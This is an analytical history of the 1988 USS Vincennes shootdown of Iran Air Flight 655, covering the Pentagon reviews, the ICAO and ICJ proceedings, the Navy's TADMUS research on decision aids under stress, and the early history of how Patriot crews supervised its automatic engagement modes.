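General Crist ordered an investigation on the day of the shootdown and gave it to Rear Admiral Fogarty, the director of policy and plans on his staff at US Central Command. Fogarty's team began interviewing crews on July 6, held formal hearings in Bahrain from July 13 to 19, and sent Crist its report on July 28. Crist forwarded it on August 5 with an endorsement that amended it. Admiral Crowe added a second endorsement on August 18, and Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, approved the package the next day.

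The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains papers by Fogarty, Crist and Crowe, who disagreed on important points, so a line quoted from it may represent the view of only one of them. Fogarty and Crist both worked for the command whose ship had fired. They also lacked evidence that only Iran could supply, such as the flight recorder, the wreckage and the passenger list, which the Navy had requested through diplomatic channels.

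### Where the officials agreed and where they differed

Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all concluded that Captain Rogers had acted reasonably. Fogarty wrote that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he used, the little time he had, and his belief that his ship was in danger. Crist thought he had made the correct decision on the facts he had. Crowe saw "no other prudent or responsible course" for a captain with that information. All three judged Rogers by what his crew told him, so their conclusions about him leave open how much the crew's false reports mattered and whether anyone should be held accountable for them.

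| Point | Fogarty | Crist | Crowe | Carlucci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of descent | Could have influenced the decision | May have been pivotal | Unlikely to have settled it | Not crucial |
| "F-14" label | One of many grounds for firing | Convinced the air warfare team | Made little difference | Made little difference |
| Air warfare adviser | No action against anyone | Letter of censure | Cancel the letter | Withdrew the letter |
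| Iran's part | Shared the responsibility | Left Fogarty's opinion unchanged | Bore the principal responsibility | Was mostly to blame |

Carlucci's memorandum left these differences unresolved. It approved the findings and opinions "as modified by the subsequent endorsers," although Crist and Crowe had modified them in opposite directions. But Carlucci sided with Crowe at the news conference where he released the report.

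The reviewers disagreed about whether to issue a letter of censure. Fogarty had recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Crist let that recommendation stand, but issued a non-punitive letter to the air warfare adviser for failing to make sure that what he told the captain was accurate. Such a letter is private, stays out of an officer's record, and is meant to improve his performance. Crowe asked Carlucci to cancel it because he did not consider the adviser culpable and thought the publicity had made a private letter impossible. Carlucci agreed, and told reporters that with so much publicity "there is no such thing as a non-punitive letter." The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the decision surprised many naval officers. It also wrongly attributed the letter to Fogarty's panel.

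### Whether the crew's mistakes decided the outcome

Fogarty listed 16 grounds for Rogers's decision. Several rested on the crew's errors, such as believing that the aircraft had sent a Mode II reply, was descending, and was maneuvering to attack. Others were true. The aircraft had left an airfield that fighters used, was closing on a steady bearing, and had not answered the radio, and no American fighter was there to identify it by sight.

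Crist argued from the order of events that the reported descent was the most important information Rogers had heard by the time he fired. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the adviser asked to fire and Rogers held off. In the last minute and forty seconds, the adviser told him as fact that the aircraft had left its route and was diving toward the ship at increasing speed, and Rogers fired.

Crowe doubted that one report of a descent could have decided whether Rogers fired. He wrote that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet was still low enough to attack within the remaining distance. Rogers testified that the descent was one piece of information among many. He also had little time left to decide, because his missiles needed a minimum distance to work and the aircraft was already close enough to launch a missile of its own.

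Crowe's argument is plausible if the tactical information coordinator had said nothing, because Rogers would still have faced an approaching, silent aircraft with a few seconds to decide. It is weaker if the coordinator had read his console aloud correctly, because Rogers would have heard, between 15 and 10 miles, that the aircraft had passed 11,000 feet, then 12,000, and was still climbing. Fogarty came close to considering this second case when he wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied solely on the ship's computer data. Crowe did not discuss that opinion, though it conflicts with his own. If accurate data might have stopped the launch, the errors that kept it from the captain were important.

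Crowe reasoned similarly that without the "F-14" label, the aircraft would have been unidentified and still assumed hostile. Carlucci repeated the point to reporters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe added that even together the mistakes "do not change the picture in a decisive way."

One error led to another, but Crowe's argument adds them up as if they were independent. Crist traced both the coordinator's and the adviser's conviction to the identification supervisor's announcement of an F-14. On Crist's account, the coordinator then reported a descent because he was already sure he was watching an attack. The Vincennes also reported the identification to Rear Admiral Less on his flagship, and it was the first of three reasons he gave for agreeing to the engagement. Without it, Less might have asked more questions,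 and the coordinator might have reported the altitude on his screen. Crowe's argument leaves out both possibilities.

Crowe placed the burden of proof on the aircraft, writing that Rogers had every right to connect it with the gunboats "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." An airliner whose pilot did not hear or recognize the warnings had few ways to supply that proof, since neither a civil IFF code nor a position inside an airway was treated as strong evidence. Fogarty recommended that Washington tell Iran plainly that American ships would treat any fixed-wing aircraft below 25,000 feet as suspect. Crist struck out the recommendation, saying that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was already handling the matter.

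### Scenario fulfillment

The crew's testimony differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty asked for medical advice. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist came to Bahrain after the hearings closed, and he asked them whether the situation had affected the crew's ability to perceive and pass on the data. They suggested that the coordinator had shown "scenario fulfillment." In this account, a person under stress is so sure of what is happening that his mind rejects information that does not fit and misperceives other information in ways that keep the story consistent.

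According to this explanation, the coordinator heard the report of Mode II and became certain that the aircraft was an F-14. It was flying toward the ship and ignoring warnings, so he believed it was attacking. He would have expected an attacker to dive, and he reported a dive. Fogarty thought the way the team worked had made this worse. The coordinator regarded the anti-air warfare coordinator as inexperienced and weak, so he took the lead, and everyone accepted his reports.

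The best evidence for this is that what he said differed from what his console displayed, and that he showed signs of agitation, such as shouting. Three other members of the watch also believed the aircraft was descending. Crowe noted, however, that they might not have reached that belief independently, and they could easily have picked it up from hearing him shout "descending" over a shared circuit.

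The theory also has weaknesses. The operator who broadcast warnings on the military frequency also believed he was addressing an F-14, yet he read out correct, rising altitudes, so that belief alone was not enough to make someone misread the number. He later testified about a descent, which suggests that his memory was distorted more than his perception. The two doctors wrote only that the concept "could seem as applying." Fogarty wrote that stress "may have played a major role," but he also thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude. Nobody can compare the coordinator's exact words with the figures on his screen, because there is no recording of the internal circuits.

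The explanation still had practical effects. Fogarty recommended that the Navy study stress in ships like the Vincennes and consider a psychological profile for those serving in their combat information centers. Crist proposed adding measures of human performance to battle simulations to see how overload affects a crew. The Navy later studied the same problem in its experiments on decision aids.

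### The radio warnings and ICAO's investigation

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, ran its own investigation. Iran appealed to ICAO's governing Council within a day of the shootdown. The Council met in extraordinary session on July 13 and 14 and ordered a fact-finding inquiry. John Buche, who dealt with ICAO over the case for the State Department, recalled in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' oral histories, that the US government was "in full damage-control mode."

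Crowe had told the public that the airliner ignored seven warnings. According to UPI (1988), ICAO's five investigators found that the Airbus had no receiver for the military distress frequency, so its crew could not have heard the seven challenges sent on it. (The US timeline records only five.) The Vincennes sent three more challenges on the international frequency, and the frigate Sides sent one. Iran Air had instructed its crews to monitor that frequency at all times over the Gulf. The investigators concluded that the pilots either were not listening early in the flight or did not realize that the calls were for them.

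Crowe called the failure to monitor the frequency and respond "significantly negligent." Fogarty had been more cautious, since he found the warnings ambiguous and thought the pilot was probably too busy to listen. David Evans, a retired Marine officer, objected more strongly in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. He wrote that, according to the Navy's own report to ICAO, only one transmission was clear enough, and the Sides had sent it about 40 seconds before the launch. If that is right, a pilot who followed his airline's instruction perfectly would have had well under a minute to recognize the call, answer it and turn.

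Fogarty proposed a standard warning that would begin with the aircraft's transponder code. Crist rejected this proposal too, saying the task force had already issued an adequate revised warning.

When the ICAO Council took up the report in December, Iran asked it to condemn the shootdown, recognize it as an international crime, hold the United States responsible and call for compensation. The Council did none of these things. In its resolution of March 17, 1989, reprinted in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), it deplored the "accidental destruction" of the airliner after "errors in identification" and reaffirmed a general policy of condemning the use of weapons against civil aircraft, without condemning the United States by name.

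Iran objected that ICAO had taken much of its account from the American report. According to Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its written case to the International Court of Justice, ICAO's investigators could not corroborate most of that material and received only the public version, which had hundreds of deletions. The objection is sound for events inside the ship, where ICAO and the Navy count as one source. But ICAO's report added facts about the radio frequencies and air traffic that helped Iran.

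Crowe counted Flight 655's departure, 27 minutes after any scheduled time, against the aircraft. Iran pointed out that the flight was the only airliner due to cross the Gulf from Bandar Abbas early that morning, and that the Vincennes had the timetable on board. Since the flight had not yet passed, the crew had reason to expect it. ICAO found that delays to this flight over the previous month had been fairly small, which slightly supports both sides. A 27-minute delay was unusual, but a delayed airliner was still a likelier explanation for an aircraft on an airline route than the crew allowed.

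### Congress, compensation and Iran's case at the Court

Congress considered both compensation and naval policy. The Reagan administration wanted to pay the victims' families as an act of compassion, without accepting blame. Before the report came out, *Time* described a hearing under Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, at which few members liked the idea. Aspin said people were asking why the United States should pay while Iran still held American hostages. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, reminded the committee that Reagan had endorsed the shooting as a justifiable act of defense.

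After the release, Senate Majority Leader Robert Byrd said the report showed the ships were in a "nearly impossible position" in the Gulf. Aspin instead concluded that the Navy should expect people with little practical experience to make quick decisions under stress, and he warned against treating this engagement as exceptional.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on May 17, 1989, two months after the ICAO resolution. It asked the Court to declare that the United States had broken several treaties and to award compensation. In its written case, Iran went much further than the American and ICAO reports, arguing that the warships had not misidentified the airliner and that the F-14 explanation was an attempt to deny responsibility. The evidence does not support this. The crew spoke of an F-14 over the radio before firing and, 25 minutes afterward, reported shooting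 one down. It would have been hard to invent that story in advance, with the task force commander and the crews of other ships listening.

The United States did not answer on the merits. It argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, as the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000) sets out. Iran relied on three agreements:

- The Chicago Convention on civil aviation allows an appeal to the Court when the ICAO Council has decided a dispute under its Article 84. The United States replied that Iran had never invoked Article 84 before the Council.
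- The Montreal Convention deals with unlawful acts against the safety of aviation. The United States said it covered individuals such as saboteurs, and not armed forces in combat. Iran answered that the words "any person" include agents of a state.
- The 1955 Treaty of Amity between the two countries allows suits over disputes that diplomacy has failed to settle. The United States said Iran had made no attempt at diplomacy. Iran answered that their positions were too far apart for talks to serve any purpose, and cited the House hearings among its evidence.

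ICAO supported the American position on the Chicago Convention in December 1992, when it told the Court that its Council had handled Iran's request under other articles. This weakened one of Iran's three grounds for the Court's jurisdiction but did not affect the other two.

The International Court of Justice never ruled on Iran's case over the shootdown. The two governments settled, and the Court removed the case from its list on February 22, 1996, so no court has tested the American account against Iran's. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* puts the amount for the victims at $61.8 million, which the United States paid *ex gratia*, meaning voluntarily and without admitting liability.

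### The dispute over the ship's position

The radio warnings that the Vincennes broadcast described her as a warship in international waters. The report published in 1988 did not correct that description, though its figures contradict it. They place the airliner's wreckage 6.5 miles east of Hengam, an Iranian island, and show that the missiles hit the aircraft eight miles almost due north of the ship. Treating the two distances as the sides of a right triangle gives the ship's distance from the island:

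√(6.5² + 8²) = about 10.3 nautical miles.

The true distance was probably a little less, because the wreckage fell slightly south of the point where the missiles struck. Iran claimed a territorial sea of 12 miles, measured from its islands as well as its coast. Iran made the ship's presence in those waters a main complaint in its 1990 case at the Court.

In 1989, in the Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*, Commander David Carlson, who had commanded the Sides, criticized the Vincennes's conduct as aggressive. The matter became a scandal in the United States in July 1992, when John Barry and Roger Charles published "Sea of Lies" in Newsweek after a joint investigation with ABC News. They accused the Pentagon of hiding the ship's position and portrayed Rogers as a captain looking for a fight. Crowe, by then retired, acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when she fired.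 Later that month, he told the House Armed Services Committee that there had been no cover-up.

Fogarty's report gives the Navy's defense of the ship's conduct against the gunboats. At 0639Z, Less's staff asked the Vincennes to verify that the boats were not leaving, and its crew answered that the boats were closing. Permission to fire came two minutes later. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off and changed his mind only when the boats turned toward him. The captain of the frigate Elmer Montgomery reported that two boats had maneuvered erratically and seemed to close on both ships, and his lookouts reported small-arms fire. Iran told the Court that the Americans, not its own forces, had acted aggressively.

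The ship's position affects the argument over blame, though not what the ship's computers recorded about Flight 655. Crowe held Iran principally responsible because it had started the gunfight and then let an airliner fly into it. That argument is harder to sustain if the cruiser followed the boats into Iranian waters and fired on an aircraft climbing out of an Iranian airport. The position also makes its omission from the 1988 report more serious, since readers could not check the words "international waters" against any statement in the text.

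### What "functioned as designed" meant

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed," and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The evidence that the system was accurate is strong. The head of the Aegis program office at Dahlgren said the recorded data were among the best his analysts had ever worked with. The airliner's transponder and the crew of the Sides confirmed the radar's altitudes. A routine check later in July found one of the 16 phase shifters in the ship's IFF antenna dead and another slightly weak, but Fogarty concluded that no maintenance or equipment problem had contributed.

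Yet he also recommended changes to the equipment. He asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens, to make the gate on the hand-operated IFF device follow the selected track, and to find out why the internal voice circuits degraded under heavy use. The gate had stayed fixed, which let the supervisor attach a military code to an airliner. Because the large screens did not show altitude, the senior officers relied on others to report it, over circuits so busy that the crew had to switch between them during the action. The equipment probably "functioned as designed" in these respects too, but that does not show that the design suited a crew with seven minutes to identify an airliner.

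Crowe wrote that the Aegis system had performed properly, but he also asked for more "human engineering" of its displays. He and Carlucci had watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown at an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island, Virginia. To their "inexperienced eyes," he wrote, the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe wanted that information on the large screens so that the captain and his assistants would not have to keep looking from one display to another. He also suggested a marker to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

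Fogarty's idea of a captain who relied only on the computer data also has a practical problem. Rogers did not normally use his own character readout because, he said, his operators were better trained to read it. The air warfare adviser testified about the last minutes that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." The crew had also entered the F-14 identification into the system, so a captain looking only at his screens would have seen a fighter's name beside a track with a civil code and a rising altitude. He might have noticed the contradiction, but only if he had looked for it.

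Some critics suspected that the Navy had a motive for judging Aegis separately from its users. A congressional aide told Time that the Navy had to protect Aegis because its carrier groups depended on it, and others complained that nobody had tested the system adequately. The tapes refute the suspicion that Aegis mistook an airliner for a fighter, but they do not settle the broader complaint that a combat system includes its operators and has failed if they cannot get the right figure to the captain.

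Gene Rochlin, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied organizations that run hazardous technology, developed that complaint in a 1991 essay on the shootdown and in his book *Trapped in the Net* (1997). He thought that blaming operators for such a failure hid the role of the organization that had designed the equipment, trained the crew and chosen the mission. He borrowed a Navy expression, "having the bubble," for an officer's ability to hold the whole tactical picture in his head, assembled from screens, voices and experience. In Rochlin's account, the Vincennes crew lost that picture but continued to act as if they had it, in a ship built for a different kind of war. Dotterway used a model from control theory to make a related argument, that the combat information center lacked negative feedback, meaning a mechanism that detects an error and corrects it before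 it grows.

Both accounts explain why so many people repeated the same mistake. They explain less well why the adviser trusted what a colleague said and did not glance at the readout directly in front of him, which Crist complained about. Better screens would have helped, but this officer's readout already showed the correct altitude.

Admiral Less, on his flagship, had no such readout because his data link was down. Fogarty listed Less's confidence in Rogers and in "the capability of the AEGIS system" among the reasons Less agreed to the engagement. His confidence in Aegis thus added weight to an identification that one sailor, not the system, had made from his reading of one IFF reply.

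## Navy experiments on decision aids after 1988

After Fogarty recommended studying stress, the Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. The Office of Naval Technology sponsored it, and Navy laboratories in San Diego and Orlando did much of the work. Its researchers had two opposite failures in mind, since the captain of the Stark had held his fire and the captain of the Vincennes had not. An aid that only made captains slower to shoot would have reduced the risk of another error like the Vincennes's but increased the risk of another like the Stark's.

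*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, lists the program's five tasks: defining and measuring the critical decisions, finding out how stress affects them, and developing principles for decision support, for training and for displays. Earlier programs had concentrated on processing and distributing information faster. On the Vincennes, correct information had reached the consoles quickly, but the crew had not used it.

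The experiments took place in a simulated combat information center built from six networked personal computers, which stood in for the consoles of the captain, the tactical action officer, the anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical information coordinator, the identification supervisor and the electronic warfare supervisor. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf, where aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship and sometimes ignored warnings. Many encounters ended without the players learning whether an aircraft had been hostile, as often happens at sea. The simulator reproduced the workload and the ambiguity, but its consoles showed a cleaner picture than a real ship's, and the players were in no danger.

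### What experienced officers got wrong

The researchers first measured how officers performed with existing displays. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes a test of six pairs of active-duty officers. In each pair, one officer acted as captain and the other as tactical action officer, while other Navy personnel filled the remaining positions. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts of interest and many more in the background.

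The researchers counted an error as tactically significant if an officer lost track of the situation, failed to defend the ship against an aircraft within weapons range, or broke the rules of engagement. Errors averaged 14 and ranged from nine to 22, although the paper does not make clear whether these counts are per team or per scenario. On average, the officers took only half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Three raters ranked the error counts almost identically.

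Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to issue a warning or order a defensive step. Only two were wrongful engagements, both against Mirage fighters. The researchers counted these as errors because the officers had skipped identification in one case and warnings in the other, not necessarily because the aircraft should have been spared. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often a crew would shoot down an airliner.

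*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers in the baseline tests made mistakes like those that preceded the Vincennes shootdown. They mixed up track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033, for example. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending, or the reverse, and attributed one aircraft's past behavior to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later.

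Officers thus made these errors without fearing for their lives. The parallel with the Vincennes is closest for the crewmen who later testified from memory that the aircraft had descended. It is weaker for the tactical information coordinator, who did not have to rely on memory.

### Recognition and story building

The program's designers drew on research into how experts decide under pressure, which Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) collected in *Decision Making in Action*. In classical decision theory, a person lists every option, scores each one on several weighted criteria and chooses the highest total. The psychologist Gary Klein argued that experienced people rarely do this when time is short. In his recognition-primed decision model, experts match the features of a situation to one they have met before. The match brings to mind plausible goals, cues to watch, what to expect next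 and an action that worked last time. If they have time, they imagine carrying out the action and modify or reject it if they foresee a problem.

Evidence from Aegis cruisers supported the model. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller, whose 1993 study Hutchins and colleagues summarize, analyzed 14 real incidents and found 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were judgments about what was happening. Analysts classed about 87 percent of those judgments as feature matching, meaning that the officer recognized a familiar pattern. The other 80 decisions concerned what to do, and officers generated and compared several options in only 5 percent of cases. The percentages are inexact because analysts had to infer the officers' reasoning, and they do not measure whether the officers' judgments were right.

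For most of the remaining judgments, officers built a story to explain the evidence. The psychologists Pennington and Hastie had developed this idea from research on jurors, who arrange evidence into a narrative of causes and intentions and then choose the verdict that fits it. Similarly, when facts conflict or some are missing, officers find an explanation that connects the facts they have, and may have to assume things they have not observed.

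Both processes can mislead, as they may have done on the Vincennes. An officer may recognize the wrong pattern, and once he has a story, he can explain away or overlook a civil transponder code. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, cites experiments that found confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, in Navy personnel trained in air defense. In a study of Army intelligence analysts, displays that explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions reduced this bias.

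The case for showing contrary evidence is that an officer whose computer only announces "threat" has to work backward to the reasons to check that conclusion. Human-factors researchers call a display that gives only a conclusion a command display, and one that shows the state of the situation a status display. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison cite work by Andre and Wickens in which people understood a system's state more accurately with status displays. They also report that officers wanted access to the raw data before deciding to fire.

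### The decision support display

The prototype gave the captain and the tactical action officer a screen with several panels. One plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so an officer could see a climb or descent at a glance. It also showed the reach of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's. A second panel plotted the actions in the ship's orders against the aircraft's distance, so the officers could see which were due and which they had already taken. A third ranked the aircraft by priority.

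The "basis for assessment" panel applied the story-building theory. For a selected aircraft, it listed the evidence for and against an assessment, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. To regard an aircraft as a threat, for instance, he might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and he could then send a friendly aircraft to check.

On the Vincennes, such a panel would have shown evidence that Flight 655 was a threat, including its takeoff from a military airfield, its steady approach and its failure to answer radio warnings. It would also have shown evidence that the flight was not a threat, including its civilian transponder code, its climb and its position inside an airway. The Mode II report would still have caused trouble because it reached the officers by voice. They would have had to choose between a colleague's report and the panel, but they would have seen that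 the two conflicted.

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order to offset practice effects. Every minute, observers recorded what the captain and the tactical action officer were looking at. At set times, the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

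| Measure | Effect of adding the display |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks named early and midway through a scenario | More, significant at the 5 percent level |
| Critical tracks named late in a scenario | Comparable |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More likely, significant at the 5 percent level |
| Warnings, and illumination with fire control radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer, significant at the 5 percent level |
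| Share of talk devoted to critical tracks | No significant difference |

The paper shows most of these differences only as bars on charts, but its statistics allow a rough estimate of one. For the drop in spoken exchanges of sensor data, it gives a *t* value of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, which suggests a comparison of 16 pairs of runs. Dividing *t* by the square root of the number of pairs gives the size of the effect in standard deviations:

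2.16 ÷ √16 = 0.54.

By the usual convention, that is a medium effect. It only just reaches statistical significance, which required *t* to exceed about 2.13. The 16 pairs came from only eight teams, so they were not fully independent.

The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and were looking at it in 66 percent of the observations. They mostly used the panels meant for quick judgments, which showed an aircraft's data, its flight history and the actions due. They used the "basis for assessment" panel less, although they thought it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft.

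The experiment did not test that last belief. Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to measure what each panel contributed, so the gains could have come entirely from the altitude plot and the reminders. They also did not report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft with and without the display. Their results are good evidence that a better layout helps officers notice dangerous aircraft sooner and defend against them, but much weaker evidence that a list of contrary facts would have stopped the Vincennes from firing.

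### Automated threat ratings

The prototype's software made some judgments for the officers by labeling each track as a threat or non-threat and ranking the tracks with a fairly simple algorithm. An evidence panel gave the reasons for each rating, but an officer would open it only if he already doubted the rating.

The program's papers on the display report no trial in which researchers gave officers wrong ratings to see whether they would follow them. Later experiments on trust in AI advice examined that question. The closest evidence from TADMUS is that officers asked after the test for a way to override the computer's priorities and threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues explained that officers seemed to settle first on an intermediate conclusion, such as an aircraft's priority, and then interpret further data in light of it. If so, a wrong early rating could distort how officers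 interpreted later data, much as the "F-14" label did on the Vincennes.

A related experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School tested the effect of giving an air defense team its leader's current assessment of the situation as feedback. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, reports that team members who received this feedback coordinated less explicitly and made more errors, while their sense of workload stayed the same. One possible reason is that they deferred to the leader's view instead of checking it independently. Because the leader was human, the experiment cannot show how officers would treat a computer's rating, but it suggests that sharing a conclusion can harm a team's judgment even when it does not add to the work.

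### Training teams to share information

The program's other main line of work aimed to change how the crew communicated. Alphatech, a research company, designed an experiment called Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training, or TACT. It was based on the idea that good teams under pressure shift from explicit coordination, in which people ask for what they need, to implicit coordination, in which they anticipate each other's needs and volunteer information. The training taught members to recognize signs of stress, watch for overloaded colleagues and help them. The tactical action officer also periodically announced his view of the situation, so the others needed to report only what differed from it.

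Green took part in the experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School, where student officers formed six teams of five. Two teams were controls, two received the training, and two received both the training and instruction in structuring information. Each team fought one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before the training stage, then two more afterward. Observers rated teamwork and performance, and participants reported their own workload.

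Green concluded that the training significantly changed the teams' performance, but that stress level had no conclusive effect on it. His summary gives no figure for the size of the improvement. Each group had two teams, so one unusually able team could shift the result substantially, and even a large difference would be hard to interpret.

The experiment showed no clear effect of stress on team scores, even though the program was about stress. Sperry, analyzing data from the same experiment, found that high stress made teams less inclined to work together and worsened their communication and coordination. The simulated stress may have changed how people worked without lowering their scores enough for a difference to show among only six teams. Sperry also found that the best teams reported heavier workloads and had more confidence in their tactical action officers.

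Volunteered information is useful only if it is correct, and the Vincennes's tactical information coordinator had volunteered false reports of a descent. Training that encourages colleagues to watch each other's work could have exposed his mistake. But the officer who said "possible COMAIR" had spoken up without effect, so the crew would also have needed the habit of checking what a dissenter says.

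### From the laboratory to the fleet

The program planned to test the display and the training together in its last experiment. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had neither with eight that had both. The participants were student department heads at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School. The researchers would score their decisions and teamwork, and track the tactical action officer's eye movements to see which panels the officer used. Only four teams had finished by June 1999.

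The experiment could test whether the display and training worked as a package, but it had no full group that would have let the researchers separate their effects. Five teams had used the display alone in 1998, mainly so that the researchers could refine the procedure. The researchers also had trouble getting raters to agree on how well teams performed the steps from detection to engagement, so they redesigned the scoring form and retrained the raters.

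The training was more clearly adapted for use on ships than the display was. According to Johnston and colleagues, a separate Navy program refined one part of it, Team Dimensional Training, for shipboard instructors. In this method, a team reviews its own exercise with an instructor, looking for specific examples of good and bad teamwork. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer trainer built on the program's findings. At the time, budget cuts and smaller crews had shifted more training to the ships.

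The display was harder to transfer because it needed a connection to live combat systems. In the 1996 test it was not linked to the simulator's map of tracks, and in the 1999 plan it still ran alongside the simulator without exchanging data with it. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher later modeled how Navy officers judge air threats and gave guidelines for a display to support them, but a designer would still have had to turn that work into equipment for a ship.

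## How Patriot crews came to supervise an automatic system, 1984 to 2003

The Navy's experimental display rated threats but left the decision to fire to officers. The US Army's Patriot system, which reached its first units in January 1984, had software that could classify a track, rank it and fire on it without an operator's approval. Aegis did not recognize types of aircraft, but Patriot's computer classified tracks by type, such as ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile, and over two decades its crews came to rely on those classifications.

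Much of the public history of that change comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) tells it partly as a personal story. He had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, so he has some stake in showing he was right.

### The fire unit and its crew

A Patriot fire unit, or battery, has a radar, a control station, generators, antenna masts and up to eight launchers with four missiles each, according to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987). Six batteries normally form a battalion, which can have up to 192 missiles ready to fire. The phased-array radar, like the SPY-1 on an Aegis ship, does not rotate, so the battalion staff point each battery toward the greatest expected threat.

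The engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a five-ton truck, is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. One of its three soldiers runs the communications equipment, while an officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles that display the tracks. Under the manual, the operator at one console started and monitored engagements, and the operator at the other made sure that the battery did not fire on friendly aircraft. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides from an MIT course, states that the officer, known as the tactical control officer, handles identification and decides whether to engage, and the enlisted assistant fires the missile.

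A similar station at battalion headquarters coordinates the batteries and can direct one of them to engage. If jamming or a move cuts the link to headquarters, the batteries can exchange tracks with one another.

### How the software sorts tracks

The computer in the control station runs the radar and evaluates what it detects. Before the battery goes into action, soldiers enter the places to be defended, the areas where particular firing rules apply, and the criteria for identifying targets. The computer then applies the Army's firing doctrine using numerical values and weights, which the Army keeps secret.

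Each track gets an identity, one of several grades of friend, unknown, or hostile. The operators' screens show friends in green, unknowns in amber, and hostile tracks in red. The computer also assigns a type, based mainly on how the object moves.

A Scud, the short-range ballistic missile that Iraq used in 1991, is relatively easy to tell from an aircraft. It flies at about 3,750 miles an hour, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, while Patriot's original targets flew at up to about 1,500. A Scud also follows a ballistic path, so the computer can predict its position. When the radar detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer calculates an area of sky, called the range gate, where a Scud should next appear. The gate moves with the target, unlike the one on the Vincennes's hand-operated IFF device. The computer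 ignores anything outside the gate and confirms the object as a Scud if it appears inside.

Anti-radiation missiles are harder to distinguish from aircraft. The American HARM flies at about twice the speed of sound, according to the MIT physicist Theodore Postol, quoted in The Register's *Patriot missile*. Some fighters can fly that fast, and an aircraft descending toward an airfield near a battery also descends toward the battery's radar, as an anti-radiation missile would.

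The fullest public account of how Patriot handled this problem is the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry into the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a Tornado, which The Register reprints. According to the summary, the computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many kinds available worldwide.

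Broad criteria make the computer less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, but more aircraft will meet them. The computer did not classify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile if the aircraft sent a correct Mode IV reply. If the transponder was faulty, the computer classified the aircraft by its flight path alone.

### What the crew could stop in each mode

Patriot has separate settings for identification and engagement, and the crew can leave either or both to the computer. If the crew leaves only identification to the computer, the operators approve or refuse shots at targets that the computer has already labeled.

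In both engagement modes, the computer puts the most threatening targets in a "to-be-engaged queue," which appears on both consoles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must press "engage" for each target, normally starting at the top of the queue. In automatic mode, the computer works through the queue itself and moves to the next target if it cannot engage one immediately. An operator can still engage a target by hand. A later manual, the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), adds that the operator can override any automatic engagement decision. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

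On paper, then, an operator can always overrule the computer. To do so in automatic mode, he has to notice that something is wrong with a track, find evidence against the computer's label and act before the missile arrives. Hawley argues that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, giving an operator few chances to influence the computer's decision process during an engagement.

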